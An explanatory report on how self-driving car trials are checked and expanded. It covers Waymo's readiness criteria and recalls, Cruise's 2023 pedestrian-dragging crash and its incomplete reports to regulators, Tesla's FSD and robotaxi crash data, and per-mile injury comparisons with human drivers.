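For collisions that other people start, Waymo uses simulated tests to compare its system with a model of an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are on the hazard, a higher standard than the average driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company runs these tests before deciding whether to start driverless operation in a new operating domain, and that it considers serious injuries as well as the number of collisions.

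A specialist reports on each criterion, a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board of executives decides. The board can also limit where the new version drives, how fast it spreads through the fleet, and how many miles it covers. A cap on miles limits the harm if the predictions were wrong. For example, if Waymo expected one serious injury every 10 million miles but the true rate was five times as high, a cap of 2 million miles would allow one serious injury on average before the company had to decide again.

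Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, writing that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. Another company could therefore adopt all twelve criteria with much laxer thresholds, and an outsider reading the list could not tell. The final decision is also a judgement, because the company has no formula for combining the twelve results.

The people who write Waymo's safety case are separate from those whose methods it examines, but both groups work for Waymo. Lin and colleagues see a general difficulty with this, because the developer has the best data but also has an interest in the result. Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready.

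California's 2026 rules require a safety case as well as 50,000 test miles at each phase for ordinary cars, according to Automotive Fleet. The miles alone would be weak evidence of safety, because at RAND's crash rate for human drivers, an average driver has a 91% chance of covering that distance without a reported crash.

### How Cruise's car came to drag a pedestrian

Cruise had permission from the state to drive in San Francisco without safety drivers and to charge for rides. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs a crash there on the evening of 2 October 2023 from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by engineers. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put the company in the best possible light.

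A robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, they set off across the junction, and a pedestrian started to cross on the far side against her signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, which threw her towards the robotaxi, and then fled.

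The robotaxi had several chances to respond better. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that other road users might hit each other. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently.

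She entered the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) in front of it, when it was travelling at 18.4 mph. Cruise's engineering report found that braking at that moment would have avoided the collision. A car braking at 9 m/s² needs about 3.8 metres to stop from that speed, so the system had roughly a third of a second to react. A computer might react that fast, but a person could not. The robotaxi took about half a second to issue a braking command, and it had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her.

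The car's front left wheel ran over a woman. The car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact and started moving again a twentieth of a second later.

The car moved because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software classified collisions by where it had tracked the object just beforehand. The pedestrian was so close that the car itself partly blocked the lidar's view of her, and the software got her position wrong. The car then began to pull over, which is normally a sensible way to get a damaged car out of traffic. Engineers call the stable stop at the end of this manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". A mapping error also contributed to the car's movement.

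The car dragged the pedestrian for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The software stopped the car only because her body had made a wheel slip, which it treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

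The engineers found no hardware or software failure, much as in Tempe. The designers had not prepared the system for a person under the car.

### Whether a driver in the car would have helped

Koopman argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging, and arguably the first impact too. The claim about the dragging is much stronger, because running someone over would have got the attention of even a driver who had been looking at a phone.

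If pressing the brake disengaged the system, as it did in Uber's cars, a driver would have had 1.8 seconds after the impact to keep the car from moving again, and another seven seconds to shorten the dragging. Cruise's engineering report acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

To prevent the first impact, a driver would have had to slow down on seeing a pedestrian stranded in the next lane. Some drivers would have done so, but people who supervise automation often wait for the car to act, so a company could not have counted on the driver to slow down.

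Cruise's remote staff, who were contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over and they were too late to stop it. Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else at Cruise called the emergency services, though a bystander did. When rescuers arrived eight minutes after the crash, they had to use the car's communication system to ask the remote staff to keep it still.

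*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recommends that a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian stay where it is until a human has checked the situation. Cruise could have avoided the dragging, even without a driver on board, by programming its cars to do this. But a stationary car blocks the road, and Cruise had already been heavily criticized for this in San Francisco. Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design. Waymo's criteria also count improper stops against a new software version, so any company that uses such a measure has to make sure it does not favor versions that drive off after a crash.

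Koopman also thinks that Cruise removed its drivers too early. Its cars had repeatedly got in the way of emergency crews, and in August 2023, after one collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger, the DMV had asked the company to scale back. Cruise argued that nobody could have foreseen such a crash, and one person at the company called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through it an "insane hypothetical".

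If engineers cannot list the strange situations in advance, that is a better reason to keep the safety driver than to remove one, because a person on board offers some protection in the situations the engineers missed. But no list will ever be complete, so this argument alone would keep drivers in the cars forever. At some point a company has to estimate how often the missing situations occur and how much harm they would do, and it should record those estimates in its safety case.

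### What Cruise told regulators

The day after the crash, Cruise met the DMV and NHTSA and showed journalists a video that ended at the moment of impact. The DMV says that Cruise did not mention the dragging and that the DMV learned of it from another government agency. Cruise's law firm blamed internet problems during the meeting and the staff's failure to raise the subject. City officials, however, saw the full video and discussed the dragging with the company.

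More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging by then, including the chief executive. The company left it out of two written reports to NHTSA, one due within a day of the crash and one within ten days. A paralegal drafted the first with little oversight, but two senior employees approved a version that didn't mention the dragging. Cruise first included the dragging in a third report on 2 November, when it also recalled 950 vehicles.

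The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the company stopped its driverless service. Eleven employees who had been involved in briefing regulators left, including the chief executive, who resigned. Cruise then cut 24% of its workforce. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 federal criminal fine for incomplete reporting.

Koopman thinks Cruise's handling of regulators, more than the crash itself, led to the shutdown. However, when General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, it cited the cost of expanding the business and growing competition.

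Cruise's omissions also show how the public record of crashes can be incomplete. A regulator that relies on companies to describe what their cars did can miss the worst part of a crash for weeks, even when the company files its reports on time.

### Car owners as supervisors

Tesla sells a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. In theory, the owner has the same job as a safety driver.

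An owner supervises the system under very different conditions from a trained safety driver. A company can select its safety drivers, train them, limit their shifts and dismiss those who use their phones. It can also choose the route, such as an 11-mile loop, and set a top speed. An owner may have read only the manual, may be tired, and can use the system on a motorway at night. The car can warn an owner who looks away, but no supervisor is there to stop a tired owner from driving.

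Owners have also paid for the system to take over some of the driving, which gives them a reason to supervise it less closely. They are still legally the drivers, and under California law they remain responsible for driving safely when they use driver assistance, as NDTV's *Tesla In Full Self-Driving Mode Hits And Kills Elderly Man* (2026) notes.

Tesla's approach of having owners supervise the system has some advantages. Owners would have made most of their trips anyway, so they add less traffic than a test fleet does. They also drive in more places than any test fleet could, and may meet rare situations sooner. But bystanders then share the road with many more supervisors, whose attention nobody has tested.

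A crash in October 2026 showed that supervision can fail completely. A Tesla with FSD on hit a police car that had stopped at the scene of an earlier accident on Interstate 80 in California. The driver said he had fallen asleep, according to UA.News' *Tesla in FSD mode fatally hits 71-year-old pedestrian in California* (2026), citing The Verge. The Arabic-language news site Elbalad reports that two officers went to hospital.

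NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after crashes in poor visibility. In one of them, in Arizona in 2023, a Tesla killed a woman who was helping to direct traffic. Sun glare may have affected the car's cameras. Elbalad reports that the woman's family settled its lawsuit against Tesla in June 2026. NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025 after reports of cars running red lights and entering the wrong lane. Opening an investigation does not establish that a system has a defect.

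### The death in Vallejo

At about 2:30 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit a 71-year-old man who was walking across Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California. He died at the scene. The 26-year-old driver stayed there, gave police his dashboard video and said FSD had been on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026).

According to the California Highway Patrol's preliminary review of the video, the car was travelling at about 70 mph when the man walked from the motorway's right-hand shoulder into its path; it braked and swerved left, but its front right corner hit him. At least one other vehicle then appears to have run over him as he lay in the road, and its driver did not stop.

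The claim that FSD was on relies on the driver's statement. The police have not said whether the system or the driver braked and steered, or which of the two impacts killed the man.

It is also unclear how long the man was visible. CBS News' *Pedestrian killed in overnight crash on I-80 in Vallejo* (2026) puts the car in the second lane from the left, so he had probably crossed at least one other lane. Crossing a lane at an ordinary walking pace takes about 2.6 seconds, and a car at 70 mph covers about 80 metres in that time. Stopping from that speed takes about 54 metres under full braking, or about 100 metres including the distance covered by a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react.

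If the car's sensors or the driver could see him as he left the shoulder, there may have been room to stop, or at least to slow down a lot. If he appeared out of the dark a second before impact, neither the system nor the driver could have stopped the car in time. The car's data should show when the system detected him and who applied the brakes. Until investigators publish that data, the crash can't be used as evidence that FSD failed or that it did as well as possible.

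In June 2026, a Tesla in driver-assistance mode left the road in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the brick wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman in her front room. NDTV's report does not establish whether the system or the driver caused the crash.

### Monitors and remote drivers in Austin

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first for invited passengers. Employees called safety monitors rode in the cars. Within weeks, NHTSA contacted the company about videos of robotaxis braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road. By early 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin, two of which caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026).

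Tesla also allows remote staff to drive its robotaxis. At most other companies, remote staff advise the software, which keeps driving. Waymo, for example, says its staff can give a car information and direction but never drive it.

A remote driver was in control in at least two crashes of Tesla robotaxis, according to TechCrunch findings relayed in Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* (2026). In July 2025, a safety monitor asked for help, and the remote driver who took over sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, but both had a monitor behind the wheel.

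Remote driving is hard because the driver cannot feel the car move and sees the road after a delay. If the video takes half a second to arrive, the car has moved two metres at 9 mph, or ten metres at 45 mph, by the time the driver sees where it was. In both Austin crashes, the person who took control probably knew less about the car's surroundings than the employee sitting in it.

TechCrunch found these crashes only after NHTSA released written descriptions that Tesla had asked it to withhold. Readers could not have known from a crash count alone that humans were driving, and might have blamed the software.

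### What Tesla's crash reports show

By autumn 2026, NHTSA had 43 reports about Tesla robotaxis in its file on automated driving systems, up from 22 in July. The median speed just before the crash was 1 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), and none of the crashes happened on a highway. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026), which repeats reporting from the trade site Electrek, gives the same median and a top speed of 29 mph.

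A low speed before the crash can mean that the car was parking, had braked for a hazard, or was standing still when someone drove into it. The median speed is therefore weak evidence of who caused the crashes.

Eight crashes involved the Cybercab, which Tesla designed as a robotaxi. Four are in NHTSA's file on automated driving, and four are in its separate file on Level 2 driver assistance. The Level 2 crashes involved Cybercabs with steering wheels and test drivers. Tesla uses these cars in various places, including where it has no permit for driverless cars.

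| NHTSA file | Place | Speed before crash | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving | Austin | 5 mph | Drove into a flooded pothole, with a monitor on board |
| Automated driving | Austin | Stopped | Hit by a car backing out of a parking space |
| Automated driving | Austin | Stopped | Hit from behind by a pickup truck |
| Automated driving | Austin | Up to 3 mph | Drove over a concrete edge and a pavement, then off a kerb, with a passenger |
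| Level 2 | Philadelphia | 53 mph | Collision with a car on a highway; injuries unknown |
| Level 2 | Austin | 5 mph | Collision with an SUV; one person in hospital with a minor injury |
| Level 2 | Lehi, Utah | 11 mph | Collision with an SUV; minor injury |
| Level 2 | Tampa | Stopped | Collision with a car; damage only |

Tesla withheld the descriptions of all four Level 2 crashes as confidential business information, so nobody outside the company and the regulator can tell whether the software made a mistake, whether the test driver had taken over, or who was at fault. These crashes would show the most about how well Tesla's trained drivers supervise the car, and they include both known injuries and the only high-speed crash.

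The Cybercab is meant to drive itself, but when a test driver is on board, it appears in the same file as customers' cars. Anyone who looks only at the automated driving file will miss it. Uber's test car was just as hard to classify.

In its own safety report, published on 21 October 2026, Tesla claims no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October. AutoGuide points out that the report leaves out all miles with safety monitors on board and all miles in Cybercabs with test drivers, so it excludes the two injuries in the table. It also excludes the two minor injuries from 2025, which happened before the period began.

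Leaving out supervised miles is reasonable if the aim is to measure how the cars drive alone, but the record is still short. At RAND's injury rate for human drivers, average drivers would cause 2.4 injuries over that distance and have a 9% chance of causing none. The distance is less than the 3.9 million injury-free miles that the RAND method requires, and about 1% of the minimum the method requires for deaths.

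RAND's rate also covers every kind of road, whereas Tesla's driverless cars mostly keep to slow streets in limited areas. A fair comparison would need the injury rate of human drivers on those streets. Dividing the 43 crash reports by the 3.11 million miles would give the wrong crash rate, because some of the reported crashes happened with a monitor on board and the mileage leaves those trips out. Tesla would have to publish separate mileage for trips with monitors, with test drivers and with nobody in the car before anyone could calculate a crash rate for each.

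## How is a trial widened to new roads and conditions?

A company usually begins a trial where failures should be rare and collisions slow, gathers evidence there, and then relaxes its limits step by step. Waymo expanded this way, from suburban streets in Arizona in 2017 to freeways (motorways) in five metropolitan areas by 2026. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into closed lanes.

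### Relaxing one limit at a time

A company can relax each limit of its operating domain separately. Speed has the clearest effect on how much harm a failure causes. A car braking at 9 m/s² stops in about 7 metres from 25 mph but needs 47 metres from 65 mph. If it does not brake, it hits with nearly seven times as much energy at 65 mph as at 25 mph.

Relaxing one limit at a time makes faults easier to trace. If a company adds night driving and a new city in the same month and its cars start braking late for cyclists, the engineers have to work out whether the darkness or the local junctions caused the problem. If it has added only night driving, they can suspect the darkness first and return to daytime driving while they investigate.

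Some faults, though, appear only when two conditions occur together. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. A car could pass tests in rain on slow streets, and then tests on faster roads in dry weather, without revealing this fault.

### Waymo's route from Chandler to the freeway

Waymo began testing with nobody in the driver's seat in 2017 in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix with wide streets and little rain. A year later, California gave the company the state's first permit for driverless testing. Hawkins (2018) reported that Waymo would keep to five towns around its headquarters, an area the company said it knew well.

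| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Driverless testing in Chandler |
| October 2018 | Permit for driverless testing in five California towns |
| 2020 | Driverless rides for the public in and around Chandler |
| August 2023 | Approval for paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County |
| March 2024 | Approval for paid rides in parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula |
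| May 2025 | Approval for paid rides in San José |
| November 2025 | Driverless freeway rides for the public in the San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles areas |
| August 2026 | Approval for paid rides in more of Northern and Southern California |

Waymo took longer to expand to freeways. California had approved its use of freeways by March 2024, but in April the company still drove on Bay Area freeways only with a human driver on board, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). Waymo began offering the public freeway rides without a human driver in November 2025, according to James's *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time* (2025).

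Keeping cars off freeways also caused problems. One evening in April 2024, a Waymo car heading for its San Francisco depot could not reroute because the only alternative was the freeway. It pulled over in an area that road workers had coned off, and other cars, both human-driven and driverless, followed it in. The San Francisco Standard reports that six Waymo cars got stuck and that staff took up to half an hour to clear them.

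### Who checks each step

The company makes the first check. At Waymo, a Safety Board decides whether a new software version may drive, and a Field Safety Committee reviews road incidents and can restrict driving while engineers look for the cause.

In California, a company must also get the DMV's approval before it enlarges the area where its cars carry the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission then reviews the company's passenger safety plan but leaves the safety of the driving to the DMV, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). In November 2025, the DMV approved a larger area for Waymo and a new vehicle, the Ojai, in one amendment. The commission gave its approval almost nine months later, after asking how Waymo would protect riders during a major disruption.

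Federal regulators do not check a trial when it expands to new roads or conditions. NHTSA does not approve new vehicle technology in advance but investigates possible defects afterwards, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

California now requires 50,000 test miles at each phase, which gives a fleet only about a 5% chance of meeting a situation that arises once per million miles. The same rules let the state narrow the conditions in which a fleet may drive after approving them. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, and the weather in which its cars drive.

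### Why city driving is weak evidence for freeways

A car can use many of its city driving skills on a freeway, such as detecting other vehicles and keeping to a lane. But a car that has driven 10 million miles, all on city streets, has never encountered a closed freeway lane. To show with 95% confidence that it handles at least 999 in 1,000 of these closures correctly, it would have to pass about 3,000 without a mistake. If it encounters one every 500 freeway miles, that would take 1.5 million freeway miles, regardless of how many miles it has driven in cities.

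Braking, the usual response to a confusing situation, also works less well at high speed. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* explains that braking is often enough for a slow car, but that at about 100 km/h (62 mph) stopping takes much longer, and so does waiting for a remote operator's answer. Cruise's remote staff needed up to five seconds to connect to the car in the 2023 crash. A car at 65 mph covers 145 metres in five seconds. If it stops in a traffic lane to wait, someone may drive into it.

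A company can collect evidence on new roads or in new conditions with human drivers on board before it removes them. Waymo was doing supervised freeway driving in April 2024 and gave its first public driverless freeway rides about a year and a half later. Within another six months, its driverless cars were entering freeway work zones. Either the supervised driving had not exposed this problem or Waymo had not fixed it.

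### How a larger fleet meets rarer situations

Suppose a situation arises once per million miles. A trial with 50 cars, each driving 20,000 miles a year, meets it once a year on average and has a 37% chance of not meeting it in a given year. A service with 5,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, meets it once a day on average. If the software causes a crash in one of every 100 such situations, the trial has such a crash about once a century, while the service has three or four a year.

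The risk per mile is the same in both fleets. The fault shows up much sooner in the larger fleet, but it shows up in incidents involving bystanders, and by then the company has put the same software into thousands of cars. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo was driving about 2 million miles a week in late 2025, and that NHTSA inferred from this mileage that the one school-bus incident it knew of was probably not the only one.

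A large fleet can also fail in ways that a small one cannot. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets, although the company had designed them to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop. Hürriyet Daily News' *San Francisco power outage exposes limits of self-driving* quotes Koopman, who thought the cars' software had probably not failed. He blamed how Waymo managed its operations, because the company could not help so many cars at once.

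Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 cars each need two minutes of a remote operator's time every ten hours. Three or four operators can handle them all. In a blackout, each car might need two minutes of help every five minutes, and the company would need 400 operators. A ten-car trial in the same blackout would need only four, so it could run without much trouble and the company wouldn't learn that a larger fleet would be short of operators.

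### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In late 2025, Atlanta's school district reported six cases since May of Waymo cars passing such a bus. Austin's district reported 19 since the start of the school year. In one Austin case, according to a district letter quoted by NPR, the car passed the bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

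Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025 rather than to a new area or type of road. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo's cars were supposed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting behind the stop arm as blocking the bus and make it drive on to clear the way.

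Relaxing one limit at a time gives little protection against this kind of fault. The cars were using existing features on streets that Waymo had already accepted when one change to the predictions made a useful rule dangerous. To catch such faults, a company would have to repeat its earlier tests after every software change, including tests of behaviour that the change was not meant to affect.

Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the first known case occurred on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on too early. The company found the case through its own monitoring, installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, and decided on 2 December to file a recall covering 3,067 cars. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. When the remedy is a software update, the cars can stay on the road.

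This fault may not explain every case. Atlanta's count starts in May and Austin's in August, but Waymo did not install the faulty release widely until mid-September. The company linked only 12 traffic citations to the fault. If some of the other cases had a different cause, fixing this fault could have left that cause in place.

School bus violations continued after the fix. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus* reports a 20th citation in Austin after Waymo said it had solved the problem, while BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports at least five later violations there. The counts may differ because Waymo installed the update over twelve days. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, nevertheless told KSAT in *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025)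 that the company believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked. It covers 2,895 cars. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy.

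Waymo replied that it had made further improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is good evidence of a later improvement, because at its earlier rate of 12 citations in about seven weeks, Waymo would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November 2026. But citations depend on someone recording the violation and acting on it, so their absence does not prove that the cars always stopped. It also does not show what happened in the months just after the first fix, which is the query's main concern.

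No child was hurt in the reported cases. In its filing, Waymo pointed out that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. This is fair for a child in plain view, but a bus can hide a child until the last moment. At 20 mph, a car that takes a quarter of a second to react needs more than six metres to stop, so it could not stop in time for a child who steps out from in front of the bus five metres away.

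There are also too few cases to show that passing a bus was harmless. By early December 2025, the two districts had counted 26 passes and no injuries. The same calculation used for miles without a death gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 pass in 9 would injure someone.

### Closed freeway lanes

In spring 2026, Waymo's driverless cars entered freeway work zones 13 times. In Phoenix, one car drove past ramp closure signs on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. A passenger in one May incident told CBS San Francisco that his car sped up in the work zone with police nearby, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

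In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two reasons why its cars had entered freeway work zones. The software sometimes failed to recognise a work zone, and it sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the work zone. The second reason resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases a sensible rule overrode a more important one. Engineers can miss this kind of fault if they test each rule separately.

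The 13 entries happened on only three dates, because cars with the same software met the same closures, so they are closer to three pieces of evidence than to 13. The clustering also affects how long a company has to wait before it can trust a fix. Three days with entries out of 38 is about one every 13 days. At that rate, Waymo would have needed about 38 days of normal driverless freeway driving without an entry to be 95% confident that its fix had made any difference.

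In May, Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents, and on 8 June the Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 cars. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software that recognised work zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. It also gave remote staff more ways to help. Driverless freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the wider return in late July.

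The problem came back between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars drove into a closed work zone on Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were carrying out a traffic break on Interstate 280.

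In a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the cars behind them, often so that debris or a crash can be cleared further ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan recalls that his first one confused him but he slowed down anyway, as most drivers would. A car that gets past the officers may drive at full speed towards people who believe the road is empty.

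Also on 6 November, Waymo changed where its cars could drive, to make them less likely to enter closed lanes. Clubic reports that three more did so on 9 November. Two days later, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman welcomes the order as firmer than earlier responses. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other US markets.

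The company filed a second closed-lane recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. It attributed the incidents to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. But closed lanes are common on freeways, and eleven incidents in under six weeks suggest that the circumstances were not very unusual for a fleet of this size. Outsiders cannot calculate the failure rate without knowing how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly.

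Koopman suspects that the underlying cause is how Waymo's software learns to drive. He told The Verge, according to Clubic, that Waymo had moved towards software that learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers, and that a familiar object in an unfamiliar setting can confuse it. He gave the gap between two cones as an example. If he is right, teaching the software about one type of closure may not prepare it for another. Waymo's filing for the June recall did not discuss how the software had learned, so his explanation is an outsider's judgement.

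As of 30 November, Waymo's only remedy was to keep its cars off freeways. To return to freeways in California, it must show the DMV that its cars can deal safely with work zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The company may test on freeways outside the state with trained drivers, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*. Having drivers in the cars protects road workers better than driverless testing would, provided the drivers keep watching.

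### Hazards that a company cannot remove from the domain

Waymo's other recall of 19 November, which covers the same 4,488 cars, concerns police hand signals. On 8 May 2026, officers directing traffic at a junction waved a Waymo car to a stop, but passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's view. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that had come out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

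The officer's instruction still applied after the officer was out of view. A human driver would normally remember it, but the car behaved as though it had ended. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Both systems needed information from a few seconds earlier to act safely.

Waymo began installing a fix in mid-September, four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November. It could keep its cars off freeways within a day because its maps mark freeways. Police officers may direct traffic at almost any junction, often without warning, so the company had no similar way to keep its cars away from hand signals. Each car continued to expose bystanders to the fault until it received the update.

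School buses fall between the two. They can appear on most streets, but mainly at certain hours, and Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Stopping then would have avoided most encounters with school buses while engineers worked on the software, but Waymo would have lost some of a taxi service's busiest hours. Waymo's fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the first update.

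## Have the trials made roads safer or more dangerous so far?

Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and most objections to the company's methods can't explain a gap that large. The gap exists for pedestrians and cyclists as well as for people in cars. But this is only one company's record. People often combine it with the records of test cars with safety drivers and customers' cars with driver assistance, which are separate and much harder to judge.

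### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash regardless of fault. The human figures leave out freeways.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
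| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| An injury, with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| An injury, with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| An injury, with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63 to 92% |

The first three rows of counts follow from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals are calculated from the counts. They account for chance in Waymo's small numbers but not for uncertainty in the human figures, so they are somewhat too narrow.

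The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers, a reduction of only 48%.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues of the first 56.7 million miles, found much the same pattern. Of the eleven crash types it compared, the largest reduction was at intersections. The overall reduction in injury crashes was 79%, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

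### How the human benchmark is built

Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers by crashes per mile can still be unfair. As Lin and colleagues point out, the result depends on how researchers construct the human benchmark and how well it matches the places and conditions in which the self-driving cars drive.

To compare self-driving cars with human drivers, researchers first have to count the same kinds of crashes for both. Waymo must report even collisions that cause minor damage. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of those it reported changed every vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Police records of human driving omit many such minor crashes. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which both sets of records capture more reliably.

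Researchers also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. A fleet as safe as human drivers would look almost 1.8 times as dangerous if its rate were compared with 1.9.

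Waymo uses an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to 3.77 per million miles to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The company makes no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, yet the reductions there are as large or larger.

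Location can affect the comparison more than under-reporting does. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco cars had 0.67, which is 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below the Phoenix one. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most, to answer the objection that they keep to easy streets. It cannot adjust for time of day this way because the human mileage data are annual averages.

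The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". Waymo replies that it wants to measure the change from today's roads, and that nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive.

### Insurance claims and newer cars

Human drivers' cars are also older on average than Waymo's, so some of Waymo's advantage could come from newer safety equipment. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo to test this by comparing liability claims, which other people make when they hold a driver responsible for damage or injury.

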